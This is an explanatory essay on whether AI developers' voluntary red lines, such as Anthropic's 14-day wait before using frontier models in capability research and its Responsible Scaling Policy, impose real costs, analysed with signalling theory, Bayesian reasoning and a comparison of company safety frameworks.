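# Do AI companies' red lines cost them anything? Telling costly commitments from performance

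## Voluntary limits, binding rules and what it means for a limit to cost something

Companies that build advanced AI systems often announce *red lines*, which are limits they say they will not cross on what they build, how fast they build it, or whom they serve and for what. For example, they promise not to sell a model for certain purposes, to stop if a model becomes too dangerous, or to build more slowly than they could. No law requires most red lines, and people outside the company, such as officials, customers, investors and job applicants, have to work out for themselves whether a given one changes what the company does.

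Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, drew a new red line on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), promised that the company would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at making later models more capable. He wanted to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems improve or build their successors. The wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days he recommends as a general rule, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He also postponed a training run by six weeks, a delay he called "very substantial", as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

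Readers immediately disagreed about what this amounted to. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, judged the 14-day wait "non-negligible". The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found it so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. *Same Song, New Ticker*, in the newsletter Tech Trenches, objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check the dates. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. The jump is weaker evidence of investors' reaction to the essay than it looks because, as Tech Trenches pointed out, an index provider was adding the stock that same day and index funds had to buy it regardless.

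What a company loses by keeping a red line depends on whether the line limits use, capability or pace. A limit on use rules out a customer or a purpose, such as mass surveillance or weapons that choose their own targets. The company forgoes contracts, whose value outsiders can sometimes estimate. A limit on capability requires developers to stop once a model can do something specific, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon, so it restricts nothing until a model can do that. A limit on pace, such as a delayed training run or Anthropic's 14 days, delays the company. How much the delay matters depends on how close its rivals are, which outsiders rarely know.

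### Who can enforce a limit

A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that no law requires the company to make and that the company can withdraw. A *binding rule* is a duty that someone outside the company can enforce with a penalty or an order. The same sentence ("we will not do X") can be either, depending on where the company puts it.

| Where the limit stands | Who can enforce it | How the company gets out |
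|---|---|---|
| Press statement, essay or post | Nobody; readers can only complain | It stops mentioning the limit |
| Published policy | The company's own executives and board | It publishes a new version |
| Contract term | The other party, in court or by ending the deal | It renegotiates, or lets the contract expire |
| Charter provision | Directors and shareholders | Shareholders vote to amend the charter |
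| Statute | A public authority or a court | The legislature has to change the law |

Large developers put most of their capability limits into a published policy, the *frontier safety framework*, which links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the third version rests on trust, because the company can change the contents at any time. He did find that senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve big advances in capability, but all of them are part of Anthropic's own governance.

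In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving assessors from METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models, access close to that of its own employees, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. An *embedded evaluator* of this kind might catch a broken promise and tell the public, which is valuable but weaker than the power to halt a training run. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also doubts that the access is as full as the companies first promised, because they have intellectual property to protect.

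Contract terms can restrict either the developer or the customer. When a developer promises a customer in writing to hold a model back until it passes certain tests, the customer can sue if the developer breaks that promise. A limit on use normally restricts the customer instead, for example by forbidding it to use the model for surveillance. The developer enforces that limit and can waive it when it would rather make the sale.

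A company's charter is harder to amend than a voluntary policy, but charters state purposes. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) says the company's purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". This is broad and names no act the company must avoid, so a shareholder who wanted to enforce it would first have to show which decision violated it.

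Securities law creates a case between voluntary limits and binding rules. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had already disclosed its delayed training run in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The law covers whether the company told investors the truth, but it does not oblige the company to keep delaying the run.

Statutes place a duty on every company they cover, and a public body enforces them. CBS News reported in *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* that, as of November 2025, the US Congress had passed no law requiring commercial AI developers to test their models for safety.

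### From the White House list to if-then commitments

The American government's first attempt, in 2023, was a list of eight promises for companies, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. Companies would attack their own models to find faults ("red-teaming"), share information about risks with governments and one another, guard the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that make up a trained system), and reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and video, report what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and build systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

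Two clauses limit what this list covers and how long it lasts. Items that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than the company's current best, so a company could release any number of less powerful systems without those items applying. The companies also intended the promises to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but there was no deadline for those regulations.

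None of the eight commitments requires a company to stop at some level of danger. Several describe what a well-run company would do anyway. For example, signatories agreed to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, and to develop frontier systems for society's benefit, which is hard to distinguish from pursuing their ordinary business. Others, such as publishing the results of safety tests, require more.

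Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and other developers followed with their own. The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author worked with METR that year on the underlying idea, lists the creation of "forcing functions" as the first goal. Once a company has said it would be unsafe to train a model with certain abilities before certain safeguards exist, it has a reason to build those safeguards promptly.

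A mid-2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes the general form, the *if-then commitment*. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay deployment or development until they are. In the primer's example, the tripwire is the ability to give a malicious person advice that would leave them with a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Once a model has that ability, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

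The ideal test of whether a model has reached the tripwire would be to give novices the model and some equipment and see whether they produced a weapon, but nobody is going to run that experiment. Developers mostly use easier proxies, such as sets of questions in biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these presumably could not help a novice make a weapon, though a poor score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough to bring out what the model can do. A good score is weaker evidence that the model could help, since it may reflect memorised answers. Even a carefully worded tripwire therefore leaves a good deal to the judgement of whoever runs the tests, usually the company.

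At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in 2025, and to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. The signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

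As written, that goes well beyond the White House list, because it covers development as well as release. But the companies kept control of the decisions that determine how much it restricts them. They choose the thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and judge whether a model has crossed one. They may withhold commercially sensitive details, and their approaches "may evolve", provided they explain the change in public. They also agree to explain how outsiders are involved "if at all", so a company could comply by reporting that it involves none.

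Early frameworks tended to mix a developer's own plans with its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's revised policy now lists the two in separate columns of a table, on the ground that there are limits to what a single developer can do. In September 2026 Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary and in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

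### What a limit costs

The *counterfactual cost* of a limit is how much worse off the company is for keeping it than it would have been without it. Suppose a developer decides not to bid for a military contract that it had a one-in-four chance of winning and that would have brought $100 million in profit (the figures are invented). Its expected loss is $25 million, though newspapers will report a sacrifice of $100 million. If the refusal also attracts customers worth $30 million in profit, the company can expect to come out $5 million ahead.

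It is hard to tell what a company gives up by keeping a limit, because nobody observes what it would have done otherwise. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, but says that at other times it does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious from outside. For example, if a chip shortage would have delayed a training run until January anyway, the company gives up nothing by deciding to postpone it until then.

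A company can face costs when it makes, keeps or breaks a promise. Making one takes executives' time and legal advice, and may annoy a customer or an official who dislikes it. Keeping one means giving up the profit from whatever the limit blocks, for as long as it blocks it. If the company breaks the promise, it loses trust and perhaps staff, and it pays damages or a fine if the promise has become a binding rule.

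Backing away from a voluntary commitment can have surprisingly small consequences for a company. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, and Obsolete reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the definition was missing. A spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The company later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also included detailed warning-sign tests, which were still absent. One can argue over whether a company breaks a promise if it rewrites it first, but the visible consequence in this case was a critical article.

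A company can also keep a limit without giving anything up, because the condition that triggers it may never occur. The Carnegie primer observes that people who expect dangerous capabilities to come very late, if ever, can sign an if-then commitment and expect to do little beyond running tests. Conditions about rivals work similarly. An earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down applied only if every competitor did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed it as a pledge the company would never have to keep, since at least one competitor would always refuse.

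A limit may also cost a company nothing because the company has no business that the limit would affect. A firm that sells customer-service chatbots to shops would lose no revenue by ruling out autonomous weapons. The same is true of a large developer that rules out a use its models are no good for, though this is harder to see.

A company may also gain more from a limit than it gives up. After Anthropic refused demands from the Pentagon in 2026, its app climbed to the top of Apple's download chart, according to an Axios report relayed by Atlas Daily in *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. Downloads are not profit, and the chart doesn't account for any lost contracts, so this shows only that a refusal can have a commercial upside. Amodei describes a steadier benefit in recruitment. He writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice, and he asks them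 to tell the companies they turned down, so that those companies will copy it. He calls this a "Race to the Top". To the extent that he is right, the benefits of good limits offset part of what a company gives up.

### Costly, sincere, good for the public

In a June 2026 warning about self-improving AI, Anthropic said that slowing down would probably be a good thing if it could be done effectively. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, called this a "cost-free piece of rhetoric, perfectly timed for the IPO", as Mint reported in *Anthropic warns humans could lose control of AI*. He was accusing the company of *performance*, which means announcing a limit for its effect on an audience without changing what the company would have done anyway. When Amodei faced a similar charge of "safety theater" on CBS News in November 2025, he answered that some of the company's claims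 "can be verified now" and that others would depend on the future.

Arguments of this sort tend to mix up whether a limit is costly, whether the people announcing it mean it, and whether it helps the public. Much of the disagreement over the 14 days comes from critics answering different questions. Häggström asked whether two weeks per model could avert the catastrophe he foresees, and he would call the wait inadequate even if it cost Anthropic a fortune. Tech Trenches asked about cost and who could verify it. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writing about Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, was willing to assume that the concern was genuine, and asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

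A limit can cost a company money without being selfless or good for the public. Amodei opposes a halt to AI development partly because he thinks authoritarian states would then build the technology first. If he is right, a company that stopped on principle would be sincere and lose a great deal of money, but would leave the public worse off. A costly limit can also serve a company's own interests. Tech Trenches suspects that mandatory testing and waiting periods suit Anthropic because a newly listed giant can afford overhead that a small challenger cannot.

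A limit that costs a company nothing today can still be sincere. A company with no weapons business may put its refusal to do weapons work in writing because its founders mean it and want their successors to find it already published if a tempting offer comes. Much of the appeal of if-then commitments is that they require little at the start. People who think the danger is close expect safeguards soon, and people who think it is remote expect to give up almost nothing, so both can sign the same text before anyone has a product to defend. Regulators then start with a rule that companies have already tried.

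Preparing for a threshold can change a company's conduct and cost it money well before any model reaches that threshold. The Carnegie primer quotes Anthropic as saying that its security, red-teaming and interpretability teams, among others, had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting the ASL-3 safeguards in time. Anthropic said this in 2024 at the latest, and no Claude model triggered those safeguards until May 2025.

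## What signalling theory says a credible commitment must cost

Only the company knows whether it means to keep a red line. In economics, *signalling* theory studies how people can convince others of something they know about themselves when everyone can see that they have a reason to exaggerate. The theory began with job applicants, and political scientists later used it to explain how governments make their threats believable.

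### Job applicants and the separating condition

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants are until some time after hiring them, and so has to judge them by their visible attributes. Spence calls the attributes that applicants cannot change, such as age or a past record, *indices*. He uses *signals* for those they can acquire by spending money, time and effort, such as education.

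His example has two groups. Members of Group I produce 1 unit of value and members of Group II produce 2. Group II finds studying easier, so an amount *y* of education costs a member of Group I *y* but a member of Group II only *y*/2. Education makes nobody more productive. The employer believes that anyone with at least *y\** of education belongs to Group II, and pays them 2 and everyone else 1. Reaching *y\** therefore raises an applicant's wage by 1, which is worth it for Group I if *y\** is less than 1 and for Group II if *y\** is less than 2. If *y\** lies between 1 and 2, only Group II studies, and the employer's belief turns out to be correct.

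The same reasoning applies to a red line. Let *B* be what a company gains if outsiders believe it is committed, for example in customers and in the goodwill of officials. Let *c1* be what keeping the limit costs a company that really is committed, and *c2* what it costs one that is not. The limit separates the two only when

*c1* < *B* < *c2*.

Even the committed company would not find the limit worth keeping if *c1* were above *B*, and the uncommitted company would copy the limit if *c2* were below *B*.

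Suppose that *B* is 10, *c1* is 4 and *c2* is 15. The committed company gains 6 by keeping the limit and the uncommitted one would lose 5, so only the committed company keeps it. If the limit instead costs both companies 4, both gain 6 and keep it, and an outsider learns nothing about which is committed. At a cost of 9, both still keep it but waste more, and at 12 neither does. A large sacrifice is therefore poor evidence of commitment if an uncommitted company would have found it just as easy. A difference in cost is not always enough either, since at costs of 1 and 9 both companies still gain by keeping the limit.

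Spence also showed how a signal can become universal and useless. If employers assume that anyone without a certificate is unproductive, it may make sense for everyone to get one, and employers then can't use it to identify productive workers. The same may be happening with frontier safety frameworks. Most large developers now have one, so a developer without one would look reckless. Companies therefore have a reason to publish a framework whether or not they are committed to it.

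A committed company loses less by keeping a limit because it places less value on what the limit blocks. A developer that thinks autonomous weapons are wrong would have turned down most of that work anyway, while one that wants the business gives up all of the profit. But costs can also differ for reasons unrelated to commitment. When a firm that sells chatbots to shops renounces weapons, its promise shows only that it has no weapons business, which outsiders already knew. Spence similarly argues that education may be a good signal for some jobs and useless for others, because finding it easy to study goes with some abilities and not with others.

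### When free statements inform

*Cheap talk* is a statement that costs nothing to make or abandon. Because it costs every company the same, it cannot meet the separating condition, but it can still convey some information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who makes a statement to a receiver, who then takes a decision that affects them both. In the model, the sender divides the possibilities into ranges and reveals only which range the truth falls in.

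An invented example shows why. An AI company knows how risky its model is on a scale from 0 to 100. An official, who thinks every value equally likely, wants to set rules exactly as strict as the risk, but the company always wants them 10 points laxer. If the official believed exact figures, the company would subtract 10 points from each one, and the official would soon stop believing them. The official can still believe a cruder report, in which the company says "high" when the risk is above 70 and "low" when it is below. The official then sets the rules at the middle of the reported range, which is 85 or 35. A company whose risk is exactly 70 wants rules of 60, halfway between the two, so it does not care which report it makes. With a lower risk it prefers 35, and with a higher one it prefers 85, so it has no reason to lie. If the company wanted rules 25 points laxer, even this crude report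 would not be credible.

An announcement that costs nothing to make can still be credible. Crawford and Sobel showed, under some further assumptions, that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. A developer that tells hospitals its model is unreliable at calculating doses is fairly believable, because neither side wants an accident. A developer that tells officials it will restrain itself, so that they need not legislate, is less believable, because the officials and the company may want quite different things.

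Lying can also be costly in itself. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models senders who find it costly to misreport. They still inflate their claims, but receivers learn more from those claims as the cost of lying rises. This is one reason to take a sentence in Anthropic's share prospectus more seriously than the same sentence in an essay.

When interests conflict and people lose nothing by lying, a useful statement can quickly stop being informative. *can costly signals fix hiring*, from MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, describes an online job platform where workers could mark themselves, at no charge, as available for at least 30 hours a week. At first, workers who used the mark received more invitations and contracts. Eventually 88.6% of workers claimed to be available, however busy they were, and those workers accepted invitations barely more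 often than workers who claimed less time.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that a negotiator can gain strength by giving up the freedom to retreat, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished this from simply spending money. A government can *sink costs* by doing something expensive immediately, such as mobilising troops, so that the money is gone whatever happens next. Or it can *tie its hands* by arranging to suffer later if it backs down, for example by making a public threat that its voters would punish it for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but at a greater risk of war.

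Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, describes the difference between sinking costs and tying hands as the difference between signalling and commitment. Sinking costs reveals what a government already wants, while tying hands changes what it will later find worthwhile. An AI company that spends $50 million on a testing laboratory has shown that it cared enough to spend the money, but the spent money gives it no reason to obey the test results. If the company instead signs a contract under which it owes a customer $50 million for releasing an untested model, it pays nothing as long as it complies and has a strong reason to keep complying.

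Many real acts do both. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that a government pays for mobilisation whatever the outcome, and that mobilisation also makes victory more likely if war comes. In his model, which includes both effects, governments can sometimes bluff successfully, whereas in Fearon's models they never bluff. Similarly, an AI company with a safety team has already spent money on recruiting it, and has also hired people who may protest or resign if the company breaks its word.

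The political scientist Kai Quek noticed that Fearon's two types of cost differ both in when the sender incurs them and in whether they depend on what the sender does later. Combining these distinctions gives four types, and *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) names the two missing ones. *Installment costs* fall due in the future whatever happens, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. *Reducible costs* are incurred now, but the sender recovers at least part of them by following through. For example, a government that builds bomb shelters has already spent money it would partly have had to spend in a war, so fighting becomes cheaper and its threat to fight more believable.

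Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied the four types to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They wrote mainly for policymakers who want to reveal their own intentions and read those of others.

| Type of cost | When the sender pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | CSET's example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Testbeds and other facilities for evaluating models |
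| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only for backing down | A public commitment to test models |
| Installment | Later | No | Continuing verification, or tools that account for chips in data centres |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, the sender recovers some of it by following through | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions whose sender will suffer politically, reputationally or financially for backing down. This describes tied hands but not sunk costs, which the sender incurs whether or not it backs down. The definition also makes it easy to assume that backing down will be punished, which is the most important fact to establish. A public commitment to test models ties a company's hands only if someone notices a breach and punishes the company, and is otherwise cheap talk. CSET also lists licensing requirements under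 sunk costs. These may reveal a good deal about the government that imposes them, but they do not help distinguish between developers, because every developer has to comply.

Quek also tested whether people respond to the four types. In December 2017 he recruited 1,707 American adults online and told them that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each participant read about one type of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly", and rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 to 6. The average ratings were:

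| Type of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Except when costs were reducible, low-cost signals were no more convincing than costless ones. They were rated slightly lower, though the difference could easily be chance. Quek links this to Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of resolve. Anthropic's 14-day wait raises the same suspicion because it is much shorter than the wait Amodei recommends.

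The experiments measured what people believe about imaginary countries, which may be a poor guide to how investors or officials read a company. Comparisons between the rows are also shaky. A cost of 0 means the same thing in all four experiments, but its average rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone seems to have moved answers by more than a point. The most useful result for judging companies may be that 54% of the people who read about a sunk cost of zero still found the threat credible. If audiences are that trusting, a company can benefit from announcing a commitment that costs it nothing.

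### When a company keeps its promise

Suppose that a company has made a promise and now has the chance to profit by breaking it. If it cares only about its own interests, it will keep the promise when

profit forgone ≤ legal penalty + lost customers + lost staff + lost reputation,

with everything on the right measured in money. Say that the limit blocks a contract worth $30 million in profit. By signing it, the company would lose other customers worth $8 million, spend $9 million replacing staff who resign, and suffer $6 million of damage to its reputation. No law applies. The total penalty is $23 million, so the company signs. If it had also promised a customer $10 million in damages, the penalty would be $33 million and it would keep its word.

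These penalties apply only if someone discovers the breach. If the company thinks it has an even chance of hiding it, the expected penalty falls from $33 million to $16.5 million, and it signs after all. Outside inspection can therefore make a promise more credible even when the inspectors have no power to stop anything. The profit forgone can also grow, so a company that keeps its promise while the blocked market is worth $30 million may break the same promise once the market is worth $300 million. Money the company has already spent doesn't affect the comparison.

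Many red lines apply only if something happens, such as a model reaching a dangerous level of capability, so the relevant cost is the one the company expects when it makes the promise. Suppose the trigger has a one-in-five chance of occurring, and keeping the limit would then cost a committed company 20 and an uncommitted one 75. The expected costs are 4 and 15, the same as in the earlier example, and with *B* at 10 the promise separates the two companies. If the chance were only one in ten, the uncommitted company's expected cost would be 7.5, which is less than *B*, so it would sign too.

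An *exit clause* has the same effect. It lets the company drop or change its limit, for example if a rival does not observe it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the clause will release the company if the trigger arrives. The expected costs fall from 4 and 15 to 1.6 and 6. Both companies now gain by signing, so outsiders can no longer tell from the promise which one is committed. The committed company may have wanted the clause for a good reason, such as a fear of handing the market to someone less careful, but the clause still makes its promise easier to copy.

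So far the uncommitted company has been counting the cost of keeping its promise, but it could plan to break it. It would then pay the penalty in place of the 75. With no exit clause and a penalty of 30, its expected cost is one-fifth of 30, or 6, which is again less than 10. It signs, enjoys being believed until the trigger arrives, and then breaks its word. The general formula for its cost is

*c2* = chance of the trigger × chance that no exit applies × the smaller of (cost of keeping, penalty for breaking).

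The penalty would have to be more than 50 to deter this company. So the size of the sacrifice a company promises is a poor guide to how believable the promise is. A developer may say it would abandon a model worth billions, but if the only penalty for breaking that promise would be some bad publicity, an impostor risks no more than that by saying the same.

### How far evidence should move an outsider

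In practice, evidence seldom separates companies perfectly. A performing company might keep a limit at a loss because it misjudged the market, and a committed one might give way in a crisis. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, handles these cases:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | committed) / P(evidence | performing).

The *prior odds* are the chance that the company is committed divided by the chance that it is performing, as the outsider judged them before seeing the evidence. The *posterior odds* are the same ratio after seeing it. The fraction compares how likely each kind of company was to produce the evidence.

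Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be committed to its red lines or only performing. To use illustrative numbers, 95% of committed companies and 90% of performing ones would publish a blog post promising restraint. The ratio of these figures is about 1.06, so seeing the post raises the outsider's probability that the company is committed from 50% to 51%. If the company instead keeps a limit at a clear loss, which 80% of committed companies and 20% of performing ones would do, the ratio is 4 and the probability rises to 80%. A sceptic who started at 20% and accepted the same ratios would reach 21% after the post and 50% after the company kept the limit, so the two would still disagree about the company.

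With these numbers, silence is more informative than the blog post. Only 5% of committed companies would fail to publish one, against 10% of performing ones, so silence halves the odds that a company is committed and lowers the even-handed outsider's probability from 50% to 33%. Ten independent pieces of evidence as weak as the post would raise that probability from 50% to about 63%, but ten posts from one communications department are far from independent, so they should raise it by less.

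Most arguments about red lines are about how likely a company that was only performing commitment would have been to do the same thing. In a case study on large language models, *Decoding Intentions* gives Anthropic credit for holding back an early version of its Claude chatbot until a comparable product was on the market. It is less impressed by OpenAI's use of a system card, a document describing a model's risks and tests, to show its concern for safety when it released GPT-4. (Toner, a co-author, sat on OpenAI's board at the time.) How much credit Anthropic's delay deserves depends on what else could explain it. If the chatbot was ready and customers were waiting, few companies that were only performing would have held it back, but a company with an unfinished product or too few servers would have waited whatever its values. CSET also warns that not all signals are intentional and that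 companies may think about costs differently from governments.

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, goes further and doubts that outsiders can infer developers' intentions at all. She uses "beneficence signaling" for the many ways AI developers can show that their technology and methods are good for society, including what they visibly do and what they leave unsaid. Two companies may publish identical ethical principles, one because it means them and the other because customers like them, and in her view nobody can detect the difference. Even if the employees who wrote a statement of principle meant it, the statement may be useless for predicting what the company will do.

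She recommends looking for signals that are hard to fake. A gazelle that leaps high when it sees a predator shows that it would be difficult to catch, because a weak gazelle could not jump like that. Bright colours are a less reliable sign that a frog is poisonous, because some harmless frogs have the same colours. For an AI company, a page of principles is easier to fake, and letting independent auditors in is harder to fake, provided that they can see what matters.

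Rosenstock also warns that rewarding a signal tends to make it unreliable. She cites the often-told story of colonial officials in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. In terms of Bayes' rule, a performing company becomes more likely to produce the evidence over time. If investors start to favour developers that announce waiting periods, more developers will announce them, and the announcements will become weaker evidence. The meanings of words can also change gradually, which she compares to a manufacturer shrinking a product slowly enough that customers keep trusting the label. This could easily happen to "pause" and "independent".

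### Rich companies, several audiences and sincere motives

Critics often complain that a rich company can buy credibility, and they are right about gestures with a fixed price. A $10 million grant for safety research costs a committed and an uncommitted company the same amount, so it fails the separating condition. Large companies may also gain more from being believed, because they have more customers and officials to reassure. If that gain, *B*, is 40 instead of 10, an uncommitted company will pay 15 to be believed. A limit that would have separated two start-ups may therefore fail to separate two large companies. Giving up a share of sales is a more reliable signal, because the cost grows with the company.

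Differences in wealth can also make a sincere developer look insincere. Rosenstock points out that expensive signals may be incompatible with surviving in a competitive market. A small developer that intends to keep its commitments may be unable to afford the sacrifice that would prove it, and outsiders who demand that sacrifice will wrongly conclude that the commitments are for show.

Another difficulty is that a company usually has several audiences. Spence noted that education might bring an applicant other rewards, such as status or enjoyment, which should be counted along with its costs. A red line's other rewards should be counted too. Suppose that the limit in the first example also attracts customers worth 8, who like a more restricted product and don't care why the company restricted it. The net cost to the uncommitted company falls from 15 to 7, which is less than 10, so it copies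 the limit. The limit is then no evidence of commitment, but members of the public who see only the 15 will think it is strong evidence.

A costly act can also be good evidence of something other than what the public wants to know. A company that gives up revenue to please the researchers it hopes to hire has shown that it badly wants researchers. That may reassure a recruit who wants influence over the company's decisions, but it is evidence of safety only to the extent that recruits would leave if the company became careless. An outsider therefore needs to ask whom the company wanted to notice the act, and what that audience would do if the company changed course.

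Sincere motives mostly fit signalling theory, even though the theory is built on self-interest. Spence counts psychological costs as well as money, and he notes that people who get an education need not think of themselves as signalling. A company whose leaders would hate to build autonomous weapons has a low *c1*, perhaps even a negative one, and its refusal to build them is evidence whether or not the leaders meant it as a signal.

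The harder case is a sincere company that thinks the limit is a mistake. A developer that shares Amodei's worry about authoritarian states would count any lead it lost by halting as a harm to the public as well as to its profits, so it could lose more by halting than a cynical rival would. Its refusal to stop is then weak evidence that it doesn't care, though a company that didn't care could use the same argument as an excuse.

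The founders' convictions may explain why a company accepted a limit, but founders eventually leave. Their successors will face the same temptations with different convictions, and perhaps with shareholders who never shared the original ones. An outsider can better judge whether the limit will last by asking what the company would lose by breaking it.

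## What the wording of a limit reveals

What a company would lose by breaking a limit depends on what counts as breaking it, and so on the wording. Seven questions help a reader find out how much a promise asks of the company that makes it:

- What triggers the limit: a date, a test result or somebody's opinion?
- Who decides whether the trigger has occurred?
- What must the company then do?
- For how long?
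- Which models, uses or customers does the limit leave out?
- Who can change the text, and how much notice must they give?
- Does a rival's conduct release the company?

Some promises barely specify what would trigger them. In his November essay, Amodei says he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Stopping is about the largest sacrifice an AI company could promise. But the promise takes effect only if the people who would lose most by stopping change their minds, and no outsider could prove that they had.

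Anthropic's waiting period is more precise because it specifies 14 days and because Amodei calls the company's steps "voluntary and unilateral", so a rival's conduct does not release Anthropic from them. He also said the delay could grow over time, The Straits Times reported. But Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and when their training has ended. If the clock starts while engineers are still testing a model, some of the 14 days may pass before they would have relied on it anyway. It is also unclear whether work such as building a better tool for finding bugs counts as research aimed at making later models more capable.

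Amodei hopes to "formalize" these steps over time. Anthropic's October roadmap planned a policy on the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). That policy would be a natural place to settle such questions.

### Five frameworks side by side

Frontier safety frameworks have much the same outline but differ in the details. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared twelve of them, some in versions the companies have since replaced, and listed capability thresholds first among the elements they share. The table below applies the questions to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026).

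| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model could help make chemical or biological weapons, sabotage important work, or automate research | A model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | A model reaches a "Critical Capability Level" in a listed area of risk |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, in some cases with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Google's own governance bodies |
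| What the company must do | Keep up its current protections and publish risk reports; delay in two situations only | At High, have safeguards before release; at Critical, have them during development too | Prepare and apply measures to reduce the risk |
| For how long | A delay lasts until the company can argue that the risk is contained, or no longer has a clear lead | Until leaders judge the safeguards sufficient | Until Google judges the remaining risk acceptable |
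| Who can change the text | The board, after consulting the Trust | Company leaders, advised by the same group | Google |
| Effect of rivals' conduct | Determines whether Anthropic has to delay | OpenAI may adjust its requirements, on four conditions | In version 2.0 (2025), Google said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones |

Anthropic has had particular trouble with the trigger for automated research, which is meant to catch the start of recursive self-improvement. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a baseline year in which three times as much computing and three times the efficiency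 produce a ninefold gain. At twice that speed, two years of progress would happen in one, producing an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

In July, Anthropic added that a steady or slowing overall pace would not meet the acceleration test, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. If a chip shortage halved the rate of progress and automated research doubled it again, the pace would be unchanged and the test would not be met, even though machines accounted for half of the progress. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, whereas a steady pace may simply continue. That aim is sensible, but outsiders would need to know how fast progress would have been without AI to check the company's judgement on what caused a doubling.

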